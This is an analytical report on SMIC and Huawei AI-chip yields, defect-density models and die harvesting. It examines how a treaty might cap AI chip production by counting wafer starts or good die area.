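Companies treat the speed of this learning as a selling point. In August 2026 Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said that the defect density of its forthcoming 14A process was falling faster than that of any Intel process since 22nm, which dates from the early 2010s. But Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautions that Intel may count different things as defects now, because inspection equipment has improved. Zinsner also compared only rates of improvement and gave no actual density.

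Large dies gain the most as a fab learns to reduce defects. If the defect density in the Poisson example fell by half, from 0.26 to 0.13, the yield of the phone die would rise from 70 to 84 percent, and its good area per wafer would grow by about a fifth, to 52,600 mm². The yield of the 910C die would rise from 18 to 42 percent, and its good area per wafer would grow nearly 2.4 times, from 9,400 to 22,400 mm². If a treaty fixed one conversion factor between wafers and good die area at signing, the factor would go out of date fastest for the large dies that the cap is meant to limit.

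## What is known of yields on SMIC's 7nm-class lines

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its 7nm-class lines, so any conversion between Chinese wafers and good die area has to start from estimates by journalists, banks and a think tank. For a large AI die, these mostly fall between 20 and 40 percent. Some of that spread is probably due to people counting different things.

### The estimates in date order

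In November 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei would start mass-producing the Ascend 910C in early 2025. Its sources put the chip's yield at 20 percent, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024), which also cites a 50 percent yield for the older 910B. The two figures seem inconsistent, because a 910C is a package of two 910B dies.

In February 2025, the Financial Times reported a much better number, citing two people with knowledge of the matter who said Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40 percent, from 20 percent about a year earlier. The article defined yield as "the percentage of functional chips made on its production line", as quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal to NVIDIA H100*. The improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, according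 to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, and Huawei was aiming for 60 percent.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, disputed the Financial Times figure in March 2025, citing industry sources who said the yield was still 20 percent. A source had earlier told CSIS that about 16 of the roughly 80 dies on an Ascend 910B wafer were fully functional, meaning that they had no defects or none that hurt performance. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* calls this a yield of 20 percent. An unknown share of the other 64 dies worked with degraded performance, and the rest didn't work at all. This is the best defined of the public estimates because it specifies the die, its area, the number of die sites on the wafer and the grade that counts as a pass.

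Two banks gave a figure in between. In May 2025 Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, estimated a yield of about 30 percent for the 910C, according to TechNode. He made the estimate in passing, in a note about Nvidia (Wccftech's *Mizuho* quotes part of it). Morgan Stanley expected the 910B's yield to be 30 percent by the end of 2025 and 70 percent by 2027. Its numbers are poorly sourced, since Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took them from a snippet of the bank's report that someone had posted on social media.

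In late 2025 Bloomberg reported a yield of roughly 20 percent for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer that uses SMIC's N+2 process. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* explains that the other 80 percent could include dies that work but miss their target frequency or voltage.

The most recent estimate, made by Goldman Sachs in August 2026, put SMIC's advanced yield at 23 percent for that year, rising to 50 percent in 2030 and 75 percent in 2035, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Kim (2026), *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028*. Goldman's figure for 2026 is lower than Morgan Stanley's for 2025, and Goldman does not expect SMIC to reach the level Morgan Stanley forecast for 2027 until the 2030s.

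| Date | Estimate from | Product | Yield | What counted as a pass | Defects per cm², assuming 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Reuters' sources | Ascend 910C | 20% | Not stated | 0.24 |
| Feb 2025 | Financial Times' sources | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% | "Functional" chips | 0.14 |
| Mar 2025 | CSIS | Ascend 910B die | About 20% | Fully functional dies | 0.24 |
| May 2025 | Mizuho | Ascend 910C | About 30% | Not stated | 0.18 |
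| 2025 | Morgan Stanley | Ascend 910B | 30% by year end | Not stated | 0.18 |
| Late 2025 | Bloomberg | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Not stated | 0.24 |
| Aug 2026 | Goldman Sachs | SMIC's advanced processes | 23% | Not stated | 0.22 |

### Comparison with TSMC

The last column of the table comes from rearranging the Poisson model:

D = −ln(Y) / A

A yield of 20 percent on a die of 6.65 cm² implies 1.61 / 6.65, or 0.24 killer defects per square centimetre. Raising the yield from 20 to 40 percent requires cutting defects by 43 percent, which is a lot for one year but not unheard of on a young process.

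The defect density inferred from a yield depends heavily on the assumed die size, which is a placeholder for Cambricon and Goldman Sachs because neither published figure comes with an area. If Goldman's 23 percent described a phone processor of 137 mm², the defect density would be 1.07 per cm² instead of 0.22, and SMIC would get almost no working AI dies. Goldman presumably had in mind a large die or an average over several products.

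For comparison, CSIS reports that about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's GPU dies were free of defects when the company moved its GPUs to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020, and that Apple's A12 phone processor yielded more than 90 percent on the same process. The Nvidia chip was presumably the 826 mm² A100, which implies a defect density of 0.11 defects per cm². At that density, the 83 mm² A12 would yield 91 percent, which is consistent with the reported yield.

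A 665 mm² die would have yielded about 49 percent on TSMC's line in 2020. SMIC's wafers had 2.3 times as many killer defects as TSMC's by CSIS's estimate, and 1.3 times as many by the Financial Times's.

Two facts make it harder to believe that 40 percent of SMIC's 7nm dies were fully working by early 2025. CSIS reports that SMIC was short of the inspection and measurement tools engineers need to find the source of defects. SMIC had also been making far fewer 7nm wafers than TSMC, and engineers learn more slowly when they have fewer wafers. SMIC's lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography doesn't rule out a yield that close to TSMC's, because TSMC made both the A100 and the A12 without it.

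The forecasts look more optimistic when converted to defect densities in the same way. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 70 percent yield for the 910B in 2027 would require 0.05 defects per square centimetre, half TSMC's level in 2020. If Goldman's forecast of 50 percent in 2030 refers to a die of this size, it would require 0.10, which TSMC had reached ten years earlier.

Phone processors offer another check. CSIS puts SMIC's yield for the processor in Huawei's Mate phones somewhere between 50 and 70 percent. For a 137 mm² phone die, the Poisson model predicts the following:

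| If the 665 mm² die yields | Defects per cm² | The phone die should yield |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 72% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 78% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 83% |

Only the 20 percent estimate comes close to CSIS's range. Clustered defects would narrow the gap. Under Seeds's formula, which assumes strong clustering, an AI die yield of 30 percent corresponds to a phone die yield of 67 percent, which is within the range, but an AI die yield of 40 percent corresponds to 76 percent, which is still above it. CSIS supplied both the phone range and the 20 percent estimate, so their agreement shows that its numbers are consistent with each other, not that the Financial Times was wrong.

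The low end of CSIS's range for phone chip yields is also hard to reconcile with any of the AI chip estimates. A phone chip yield of 50 percent implies about 0.51 defects per square centimetre, and at that density only 3 percent of Ascend dies would work. Either the true phone chip yield was near 70 percent, or many phone dies failed for reasons unrelated to their area.

### Why the estimates disagree

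CSIS suggests that the Financial Times's sources may have counted degraded dies as good. On a wafer with 80 sites, 40 percent is 32 dies, which could be 16 that work fully and 16 that work in part. Both estimates would then be correct for the same wafer. The newspaper's phrase "functional chips" could include degraded dies, but including them doesn't explain the reported doubling. If the newspaper's sources counted degraded dies in both years, the yield did rise, and CSIS's sources were wrong to think that nothing had changed.

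Packaging losses could explain another part of the spread. CSIS's sources said that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. If 40 percent of dies pass at wafer sort and 75 percent of packages survive, 30 percent of the original dies end up in a working 910C, which matches Mizuho's figure. Nobody has shown that Mizuho calculated it this way, but a "910C yield" of 30 percent and a die yield of 40 percent could both be correct.

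The two figures from 2024, 50 percent for the 910B and 20 percent for the 910C, might have a similar explanation. Squaring the 910B's yield, on the assumption that both dies in a 910C must work, gives 25 percent, and a package yield of 80 percent lowers that to 20. Squaring the yield would be a mistake, since Huawei can test dies before pairing them.

The 50 percent figure may instead describe dies made by TSMC. The dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC were 910B dies, according to CSIS, and the 49 percent calculated above for TSMC's line nearly matches the reported figure. CSIS's estimate for 910B dies made by SMIC was far lower, which fits this explanation better than the squaring one, though both explanations are guesses.

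Every figure for the 910C warrants caution because a teardown of the chip found logic dies from TSMC, according to Epoch AI. If, for example, half of the die sites were on TSMC wafers with a yield of 49 percent and half were on SMIC wafers with a yield of 20 percent, the combined yield would be roughly 35 percent, which might be mistaken for SMIC's.

An outsider also cannot work out SMIC's yield from the number of chips Huawei ships. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by IEEE ComSoc, Huawei's output projections for 2025 and 2026 include dies it already had in inventory, as well as internal estimates of yield. Dividing the projected number of chips by the number of SMIC wafers would therefore attribute dies to SMIC that it did not make.

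Finally, everyone who claimed direct knowledge is anonymous. The Financial Times relied on two people, and CSIS attributes its count of 16 good dies to one source. Huawei benefits if customers expect a plentiful supply of Ascends. The CSIS paper argues for stricter enforcement of US export controls, and a low yield at SMIC is evidence that the controls work. Either figure could still be accurate, but outsiders have no test data to check it against.

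The best supported yield for fully working 665 mm² dies is 20 percent in early 2025, and 30 percent by the end of that year would be unsurprising. A yield of 40 percent is most plausible if it includes partly working dies. A wafer with 80 die sites provides 10,600 mm² of good die area at 20 percent yield and 21,300 mm² at 40 percent. So even with a complete and honest count of SMIC's wafers, another state's estimate of good die area could be off by a factor of two.

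### The Ascend 950 redesign

Huawei's design choices are some evidence that it had trouble with large dies. It switched from two 665 mm² dies in the 910C to two 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950, which cut the logic die area in each package from 1,330 to 800 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield.

A smaller die would have raised the yield under any of the three estimates. If the 665 mm² die yields 20 percent, a 400 mm² die on the same line should yield 38 percent. The smaller die should yield 48 percent if the larger one yields 30 percent, and 58 percent if the larger one yields 40 percent. An outsider therefore can't infer from the redesign which estimate is right.

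But Huawei moved the 950 to SMIC's newer N+3 process, which probably has more defects. The market research firm TrendForce describes N+2 as still the most stable and highest-yielding advanced process in China. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights confirmed from a teardown that SMIC can make a phone processor, the Kirin 9030, on N+3. But it predicted that yields would be low on much larger dies because the process is new and older lithography is limited, and concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips.

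Huawei has gone ahead anyway, and Epoch AI reports that one version of the 950 was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The smaller dies let Huawei tolerate a somewhat higher defect density. Even if N+3 had 0.40 defects per square centimetre, two-thirds more than CSIS's estimate implies for N+2, a 400 mm² die would still yield 20 percent. TechInsights became more hopeful two months later. In *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), it expects reasonable yields from smaller dies joined by advanced packaging.

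Yield may not be the only reason for the smaller dies. N+3 packs transistors more tightly than N+2, so the same circuit needs less area. A purported photograph of the 950 also appears to Epoch AI to show separate input and output dies beside the two compute dies. If Huawei moved those functions off the main dies, some of the area has only shifted elsewhere in the package. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* suggests that the new chip is in some respects weaker than the old one, which could mean that Chinese fabs are struggling to make high-performing AI chips in quantity.

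### How many wafers SMIC can start

Published figures for wafer starts differ by more than a factor of two, even though wafer starts should be easier to estimate than yields because machines and buildings are hard to hide.

In March 2025 CSIS put SMIC's 7nm production at 20,000 wafers a month and reported a target of 50,000 by the end of the year. SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month across two Shanghai fabs, one for 14nm chips and one for 7nm and 5nm, but it lacked American tools for etching, depositing films and inspection. CSIS's sources said that SMIC got these tools through a deal completed in early 2025, in which it bought machines that two other Chinese chipmakers and a Huawei fab had acquired legally. After that, floor space was the main limit.

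Later estimates in 2025 also projected growth. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%, 7nm Capacity Reportedly to Double* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that SMIC would double its 7nm capacity in 2026. In September, Patel and colleagues published the estimates of 45,000 starts a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and forecast 80,000 for 2027.

In February 2026, Nikkei put the whole country's output at less than half of that. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes expansion plans at SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and several fabs linked to Huawei. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts current output at fewer than 20,000 wafers and the goal at 100,000 within one to two years. According to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*,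 these are wafer starts per month, and China wants to add another 500,000 by 2030.

Both figures could be right if Nikkei counted actual starts, since Patel and colleagues estimated capacity. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was using 93.7 percent of its capacity by the middle of the year, which would make idle machines a weaker explanation by then. But that percentage covers the whole company, and most of SMIC's business is in older chips, so the advanced lines could be much emptier or completely full.

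In August 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast that SMIC would add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity each year until 2031, and 20,000 each year after that until 2035. It expected China's supply of advanced wafers to grow by 46 percent a year (a rate also reported in Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says*, 2026) and to reach 410,000 a month in 2035. Puzzlingly, these figures also imply a supply of only about 9,000 wafers a month in 2025.

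Goldman's demand figures give nearly the same result. It expects demand to grow by 17 percent a year to 619,000 wafers a month in 2035, which implies about 129,000 in 2025. It also says China was 92 percent short of what it needed in 2025, so domestic fabs supplied about 10,000 wafers a month.

Goldman may be counting only the good part of each wafer. If SMIC made 45,000 wafers a month and 23 percent of the dies worked, it supplied the equivalent of about 10,000 perfect wafers. But this explanation fits the later years poorly. Even if SMIC started from 45,000 and always added the maximum, it would make about 425,000 wafers a month in 2035, equivalent to about 320,000 perfect ones at a 75 percent yield. Other Chinese fabs would have to supply the remaining 90,000. Alternatively, Goldman may count whole wafers and believe that SMIC made very few of them in 2025. Anyone who wanted to base a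 cap on this forecast would first have to ask Goldman which it counts.

SMIC also no longer accounts for all of China's 7nm-class capacity. Hua Hong can reportedly make 7nm-class chips too, and Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates another group of fabs, and cite reporting that these could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. There are no public yield estimates for Hua Hong's 7nm-class production or for the Huawei fabs.

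### The share that goes to AI chips

Most of SMIC's advanced wafers have gone to products other than AI chips. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 AI wafers a month in 2025 and at most 18,000 by 2027, according to Zafar. Those forecasts are about 16 percent of the capacity Patel and colleagues estimate for 2025 and 22 percent of their estimate for 2027. Using Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 wafers, the 2025 share is more than a third.

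Low yields are one reason for the low share. Patel and colleagues explain that small phone processors made better business sense for SMIC while so many large dies failed. They add that SMIC could change this quickly, because other Chinese phone makers can still buy their processors from TSMC. AI chipmakers do want the capacity. Liang and Li, in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (July 2026), named limited 7nm-class capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill.

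Estimates of how many dies these wafers produced vary even more than the yield estimates do. Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in 2025, according to Tsai and Li, which would take 500,000 good dies. The forecast for SMIC by Patel and colleagues, given earlier in chips, comes to about 2.5 million dies. At Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers a month and its assumed 78 dies per wafer, 2.5 million good dies would mean a yield of 38 percent, and Huawei's plan would mean 8 percent. The 38 percent is close to the Financial Times's figure, but it combines one firm's die forecast with another firm's wafer figure.

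Some published die totals don't match the wafer counts and yields given with them. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies per month. But 20,000 wafers have only 1.6 million die sites, so they must mean millions per year. At a yield of 20 percent, those wafers would supply 3.8 million good dies a year. In another scenario, which 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* attributes to SemiAnalysis, the publisher of Patel and colleagues' study, Huawei would get more than 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave half of its output to Ascends, even with a yield below 50 percent. Half of 60,000 wafers a month is 90,000 a quarter, with 7.2 million die sites, so 5 million good dies would need a yield of about 70 percent.

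The same article cites a JP Morgan forecast in a unit very close to good die area. The forecast puts Huawei's supply at 600,000 to 650,000 "700 mm²-equivalent" dies, or 420 to 455 million square millimetres. Adjusting for die size makes sense now that Huawei sells chips with dies of both 665 and 400 mm².

The smaller dies also reduce the number of wafers that Huawei needs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s of all versions in 2026. If N+3 has 0.24 defects per square centimetre and 80 percent of packages survive, these chips would take about 4,100 wafer starts a month. That is 7 percent of the 60,000 monthly starts that Patel and colleagues estimate for the year, or about a fifth of the output that Nikkei reported in February.

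## How partly disabled dies change the count

CSIS's source counted 16 fully functional dies on an Ascend 910B wafer with about 80 sites, but some of the other 64 could still compute. Huawei can disable the defective parts of those dies and sell them too, a practice called die harvesting, which could more than double the good die area on the same wafer.

### From a bad core to a lower grade

Harvesting works because an AI chip consists largely of copies of one small processor, or core. Nvidia calls these cores streaming multiprocessors, and Huawei calls them AI cores. If one core is broken, the others can do its work and the chip is only slightly slower.

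Chipmakers have long sold partly disabled dies. Willison's *100x Defect Tolerance* quotes an example from the chipmaker Cerebras: Intel's Core Duo of 2006 had two cores, and if one was faulty, Intel disabled it and sold the chip as a Core Solo.

On an AI chip, the process starts at wafer sort, where a tester runs patterns through each core separately to find the bad ones. The maker then disconnects the bad cores by programming fuses on the die, which are tiny links that a pulse of current changes permanently. Software can use only the remaining cores. The maker bins the die by its number of working cores and sells it as a lower grade.

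Makers switch off good cores too, because customers expect every chip of a given model to perform alike. According to Nvidia (2022), the die in its H100 has 144 cores on 814 mm². The company enables 132 of them in the version for its own server boards and 114 in a version for standard card slots. If a die for the server version has three bad cores, Nvidia also switches off nine good ones. The die has spare memory circuits as well, and Nvidia enables 50 of its 60 megabytes of cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers.

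Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell family, has 80 cores on each of its two dies, with 148 of the 160 enabled. The number enabled on a single die varies. In *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, Chen and Patel (2026) worked out which cores shared a die by timing how long each core took to reach different parts of the chip's memory. On the chip they measured, one die seemed to have 78 enabled cores and the other 70, though they had to guess where a few cores were.

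The same die can also serve different markets. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* describes a 750 mm² Nvidia die with 192 cores. Nvidia enables 188 of them in the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, and 170 in the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

Huawei's Ascend 910B is less well documented. CSET found that its models have 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 on the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made. CSET suggested that either the new die also had 32 cores but SMIC's yields were too low for Huawei to use them all, or Huawei had designed a die with fewer cores. Photographs of the silicon support the second explanation, showing a 665.61 mm² die that appears to have 25 cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. Huawei therefore probably switches off at most five cores on a 910B, not as many as twelve.

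The top model, the 910B1, originally had all 25 cores enabled, so a single bad core disqualified a die. CSET believes Huawei later lowered the requirement to 24. The cheaper 910B3 and 910B4 have 20 cores each, judging by the formula CSET uses to calculate their performance.

Huawei planned for harvesting from the start with the Ascend 950. According to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, Huawei's white paper lists 36 cores across the chip's two dies, and Huawei sells the chip in grades of 36, 32 and 28 cores. A card with the 28-core grade went on sale in March 2026. Huawei's Atlas 650E server seems to use that grade too. Huawei rates the server's eight chips at a combined 12.48 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, or 1.56 quadrillion each, which matches the rating for the 28-core grade.

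| Chip | Cores on the silicon | Cores enabled | Share enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, server version | 144 | 132 | 92% |
| Nvidia H100, card version | 144 | 114 | 79% |
| Nvidia B200 (two dies) | 160 | 148 | 93% |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 192 | 188 | 98% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 192 | 170 | 89% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | Apparently 25 | 20 to 25 | 80–100% |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (two dies) | 36 | 28, 32 or 36 | 78–100% |

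### The yield of a die with spare cores

A harvested die has to pass two hurdles. The circuitry that exists only once must be free of killer defects, and no more than a certain number of cores may be bad. The yield is the product of the two probabilities:

Y = Y₀ × Σ C(N, j) × (1 − y)^j × y^(N − j), summed from j = 0 to j = k

Y₀ is the probability that the unrepeated circuitry is clean, N is the number of cores, y is the probability that any one core works, and k is the largest number of bad cores the maker will accept. C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N cores are bad. The sum is the binomial probability of at most k failures in N tries. *Theseus* (2024), a study of wafer-sized chips, uses the same sum for a block of cores with spares but has no factor for unrepeated circuitry.

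Suppose a 665 mm² die has 32 cores that cover 60 percent of its area, and is made on a line with 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Each core occupies 12.5 mm² and receives 0.032 defects on average, so 96.8 percent of cores work. The other 266 mm² receives 0.69 defects on average and has no defects on 50 percent of dies.

All 32 cores work on 35 percent of dies, and the unrepeated circuitry works on 50 percent. Multiplying the two gives a yield of 18 percent for perfect dies, the same as the Poisson model gave for the whole die. Accepting dies with up to two bad cores raises the yield to 46 percent, because 92 percent of dies have no more than two. Accepting up to four raises it only to 50 percent, because almost every remaining failure is in the unrepeated circuitry.

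| Condition of the die | Dies on a wafer with 80 sites | Yield if the maker accepts these and all better dies |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 cores work | 14 | 18% |
| One bad core | 15 | 36% |
| Two bad cores | 8 | 46% |
| Three or more bad cores | 3 | 50% |
| Defect in unrepeated circuitry | 40 | – |

The 50 percent ceiling depends on how much of the die the cores cover. Harvesting could raise the yield to at most 35 percent if they covered 40 percent of the die, and to at most 71 percent if they covered 80 percent. The example also somewhat underestimates how many dies survive defects outside the cores, since real chips have spares there too. The H100 has extra cache and memory controllers, and CSET reports that the 910B4 appears to use only two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while the other 910B models use four. A die with a broken memory connection might therefore still be usable as a 910B4.

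In another respect the formula is optimistic, because a working core is useless if it can't exchange data with the others. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* counts a chip as functional only if enough of its working cores are still connected to each other.

Clustered defects reduce the benefit of harvesting. Suppose the defect density varies from die to die with a cluster parameter of 3. Then 26 percent of dies are perfect and 50 percent have at most two bad cores, so harvesting roughly doubles the yield instead of multiplying it by 2.6. Clustering leaves more dies free of defects, but the defective dies are more likely to have too many bad cores to save.

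### What harvesting does to the two units

Harvesting brings good die area closer to wafer area. In the unclustered example, the good area on a wafer rises from 9,400 to 24,500 mm², or from 13 to 35 percent of the wafer, when the maker accepts two bad cores per die. Without harvesting, a wafer of phone processors has almost five times as much good area as a wafer of large AI dies. If the maker harvests only the AI dies, the ratio falls to 1.8. An outsider who knows only the number of wafers would then make a smaller mistake by ignoring die size.

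Nearly all the area that partly disabled dies add to the count is working silicon. On a die with 32 cores, two disabled cores take up one sixteenth of the core area and less than 4 percent of the die. A chip with 30 working cores should perform about 94 percent as well as one with 32 at the same clock speed, so a treaty can't count partly disabled dies as scrap.

The drawback is that the number of good dies now depends on the maker's product list. If the 910B's 25 cores also covered 60 percent of the die, and the defect density were 0.26, the formula would give 14 good dies per wafer when all 25 cores must work and 29 when only 24 must. Huawei could then have about doubled the good die area of its top model by lowering the core count in its data sheet from 25 to 24, with no change in SMIC's wafer output or defect density.

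Press reports can also blur the difference between grades. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, automatic translations of a Korean article differed on whether it described four out of five 910B processors as unusable or merely as having defects.

### Three ways to count a harvested die

A treaty that caps good die area could count all of a harvested die's area, only the enabled part, or none of it. To compare these rules, suppose the maker in the 32-core example at first sells only perfect dies and stores the rest. It later introduces a 30-core grade for dies with one or two bad cores, and then a 28-core grade for dies with three or four. The table gives the total good area counted for one wafer under each rule.

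| Rule | Only perfect dies on sale | 30-core grade added | 28-core grade added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the full area | 9,400 mm² | 24,500 mm² | 26,600 mm² |
| Count the enabled area | 9,400 mm² | 23,900 mm² | 25,800 mm² |
| Count only fully working dies | 9,400 mm² | 9,400 mm² | 9,400 mm² |

Counting only fully working dies gives a stable number, because launching a new product doesn't change how many dies fully work. But it misses most of the silicon that the maker sells. The extreme case is Cerebras, which makes one chip from each wafer. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance*, the article that Willison quotes, reports 970,000 cores on the company's WSE-3, of which 900,000 are active. At a defect density of 0.26, a wafer has about 184 killer defects, so the chance of a perfect wafer-sized chip is practically zero. A state could make thousands of these chips and report no good die area. Designers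 of conventional chips could also exploit the rule by putting one deliberately broken core on every die.

The best argument for counting only the enabled area is that it would track computing power more closely. The 28-core Ascend 950 performs 22 percent fewer 4-bit operations per second than the 36-core grade. If cores covered 60 percent of its dies, the 28-core grade would use 13 percent less of the allowance under an enabled-area count, but the same amount under a full-area count.

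But the enabled area is hard to establish. Inspectors would need to know the area of a core in every design and the fuse settings of every die, since a B200's 148 cores can apparently be split 78 and 70 between its two dies. Even the number of cores on the silicon may not be public. Nvidia lists 224 cores for Rubin, its newest chip, but doesn't say whether the dies contain more.

A state could also exploit an enabled-area count by having cores turned back on later. A maker could disable half of the cores on a working die, which would reduce its counted area by 30 percent in the example and let the state make 43 percent more dies under the same cap. If the maker disabled the cores by blowing fuses, they would be lost permanently. If it disabled them in software, it could turn them back on after the state left the treaty. The treaty would therefore have to count a core as enabled unless the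 maker had permanently disconnected it.

A die's final grade may also remain undecided for months. Huawei uses the same die in two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR, scheduled for early 2026, has at most 32 cores. Only the 950DT, originally scheduled for the fourth quarter, comes in a 36-core grade. If Huawei had two perfect dies in the spring, it could switch off four good cores and sell the pair as a 950PR, or store the pair for a 950DT. An inspector counting enabled area would have to wait for that decision or revise the count afterwards.

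Counting the full area avoids this problem, because a die counts the same against the allowance whether or not Huawei enables all of its cores. An inspector can also measure the die directly. The rule does overcount lower grades, but by less than 4 percent of the die's area when only two of 32 cores are off. It would need to apply to the die's design rather than to the product, so that a state couldn't avoid the cap by labelling partly disabled AI dies as parts for gaming cards.

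Dies that the maker keeps as rejects are a more serious weakness of both full-area and enabled-area counts. Before the 30-core grade exists, the wafer in the example has 14 dies that count and another 23 that don't because they have one or two bad cores. A state that finished 60,000 such wafers in a year would report about 850,000 good dies and hold another 1.4 million usable ones in storage, which it could sell later by announcing a new grade. If the treaty counts dies only at wafer sort, the stored dies would never count against the state's allowance. If it counts them when the maker re-grades them, a state planning to leave the treaty could wait to re-grade them until it had left.

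There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a chipmaker stockpiling AI dies in this way, and chipmakers normally have good reason to sell them sooner. A cap would change that incentive, because dies that don't count toward it would be valuable to a state that expects to need more chips than the cap allows it to make.

One remedy is to define a good die without reference to any product. The treaty could count the full area of every die in which the unrepeated circuitry and, say, at least half of the cores work. The wafer in the example would then have 26,600 mm² of good die area from the start, whatever the maker chose to sell. Inspectors would still have to check that the maker had set its test limits honestly.

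A stricter remedy is to count every die until the maker destroys it in front of an inspector. The maker would gladly destroy the 40 dies with fatal defects, because keeping them would use up its allowance, but it would have to choose between destroying the partly working dies and counting them against its allowance. Engineers need some failed dies to find out what went wrong, so the treaty would have to exempt a small number. The count for each wafer would start at the area of all its complete dies, 53,200 mm² in the example, and fall only as the maker destroyed dies. For a known die size, the total starting count is the number of finished wafers multiplied by a constant.

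## What the same cap permits under each count

Suppose a treaty lets each of two states start 20,000 AI wafers a month. Both make 665 mm² dies, with 80 sites on a wafer, and every wafer they start becomes a finished wafer. State A's die yield is 60 percent and State B's is 20 percent, so State A gets 960,000 good dies a month and State B gets 320,000.

If the treaty instead caps good die area at 212.8 million square millimetres a month for each state, each can make 320,000 of these dies. State A reaches that limit after starting about 6,700 wafers, while State B still needs all 20,000.

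| | Good dies a month under a cap of 20,000 starts | Starts a month under a cap of 320,000 good dies |
|---|---|---|
| State A, 60% yield | 960,000 | 6,700 |
| State B, 20% yield | 320,000 | 20,000 |
| State B after its yield rises to 40% | 640,000 | 10,000 |

The three yields come from the Financial Times's account of Huawei. One is Huawei's target of 60 percent, which TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) describes as the industry standard for similar chips. The size of the cap is also realistic, because *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* reports the bank's forecast that capacity at 7nm and below would grow from 22,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 42,000 in 2026. State A would have a further advantage under either cap if its process fitted more transistors into each square millimetre.

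Negotiators could equalize output under a wafer cap by giving State A 6,700 starts and State B 20,000. Both would then make 320,000 dies a month until either state's yield changed. But State A would have to accept a third as many wafers as its rival.

### When State B's yield doubles

If State B's engineers raise its yield from 20 to 40 percent, the wafer cap lets it make 640,000 good dies a month instead of 320,000. Inspectors counting starts would record 20,000 both before and after the improvement. Under the area cap, State B would have to halve its starts to 10,000.

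Patel and colleagues write that better yield would let SMIC make more Ascend dies from the same number of wafers, and that its best engineers are working on improving it. A wafer cap would strengthen that incentive, because better yield would be one of the few legal ways to make more chips. Under an area cap, better yield would still save State B the cost of processing 10,000 wafers a month, but wouldn't let State B make more chips.

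SMIC was reportedly aiming for 50,000 wafers a month. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* calculates that this many wafers at a 20 percent yield would supply 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, ignoring packaging losses. A treaty that froze SMIC at 50,000 wafer starts a month would permit 800,000 chips a month once the yield reached 40 percent.

State A has less room to improve. With a perfect yield, it would make 1.6 million dies a month, 1.7 times its earlier output, whereas State B would make five times its own. Over time, a wafer cap therefore favours the state that starts with the worse fab. State A might tolerate this if it expected to stay ahead, but State B's output could still grow under the cap.

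A wafer cap would work much better between two states with mature fabs. If both had a yield of 80 percent, their outputs would be equal, and neither could raise its output by more than a quarter through better yield. They also wouldn't have to agree on what makes a die good. SMIC's yield on large AI dies is far below that level.

### Idle production lines

Once State B's yield has doubled, the area cap leaves it with 10,000 starts a month that it can't use for AI dies. If the agreement failed, it could restart those lines and make 640,000 dies a month.

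This flaw in the area cap is less serious than it sounds, because the wafer cap would have let State B make 640,000 dies a month all along. After two years, State B would have 7.7 million more dies under the wafer cap than under the area cap. Under the area cap, its rivals would face the risk that State B might later make chips it would already have under the wafer cap.

The extra chips would also take time to arrive. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package. If State B's lines were as slow as SMIC's, other states would have about eight months to respond after State B restarted its lines.

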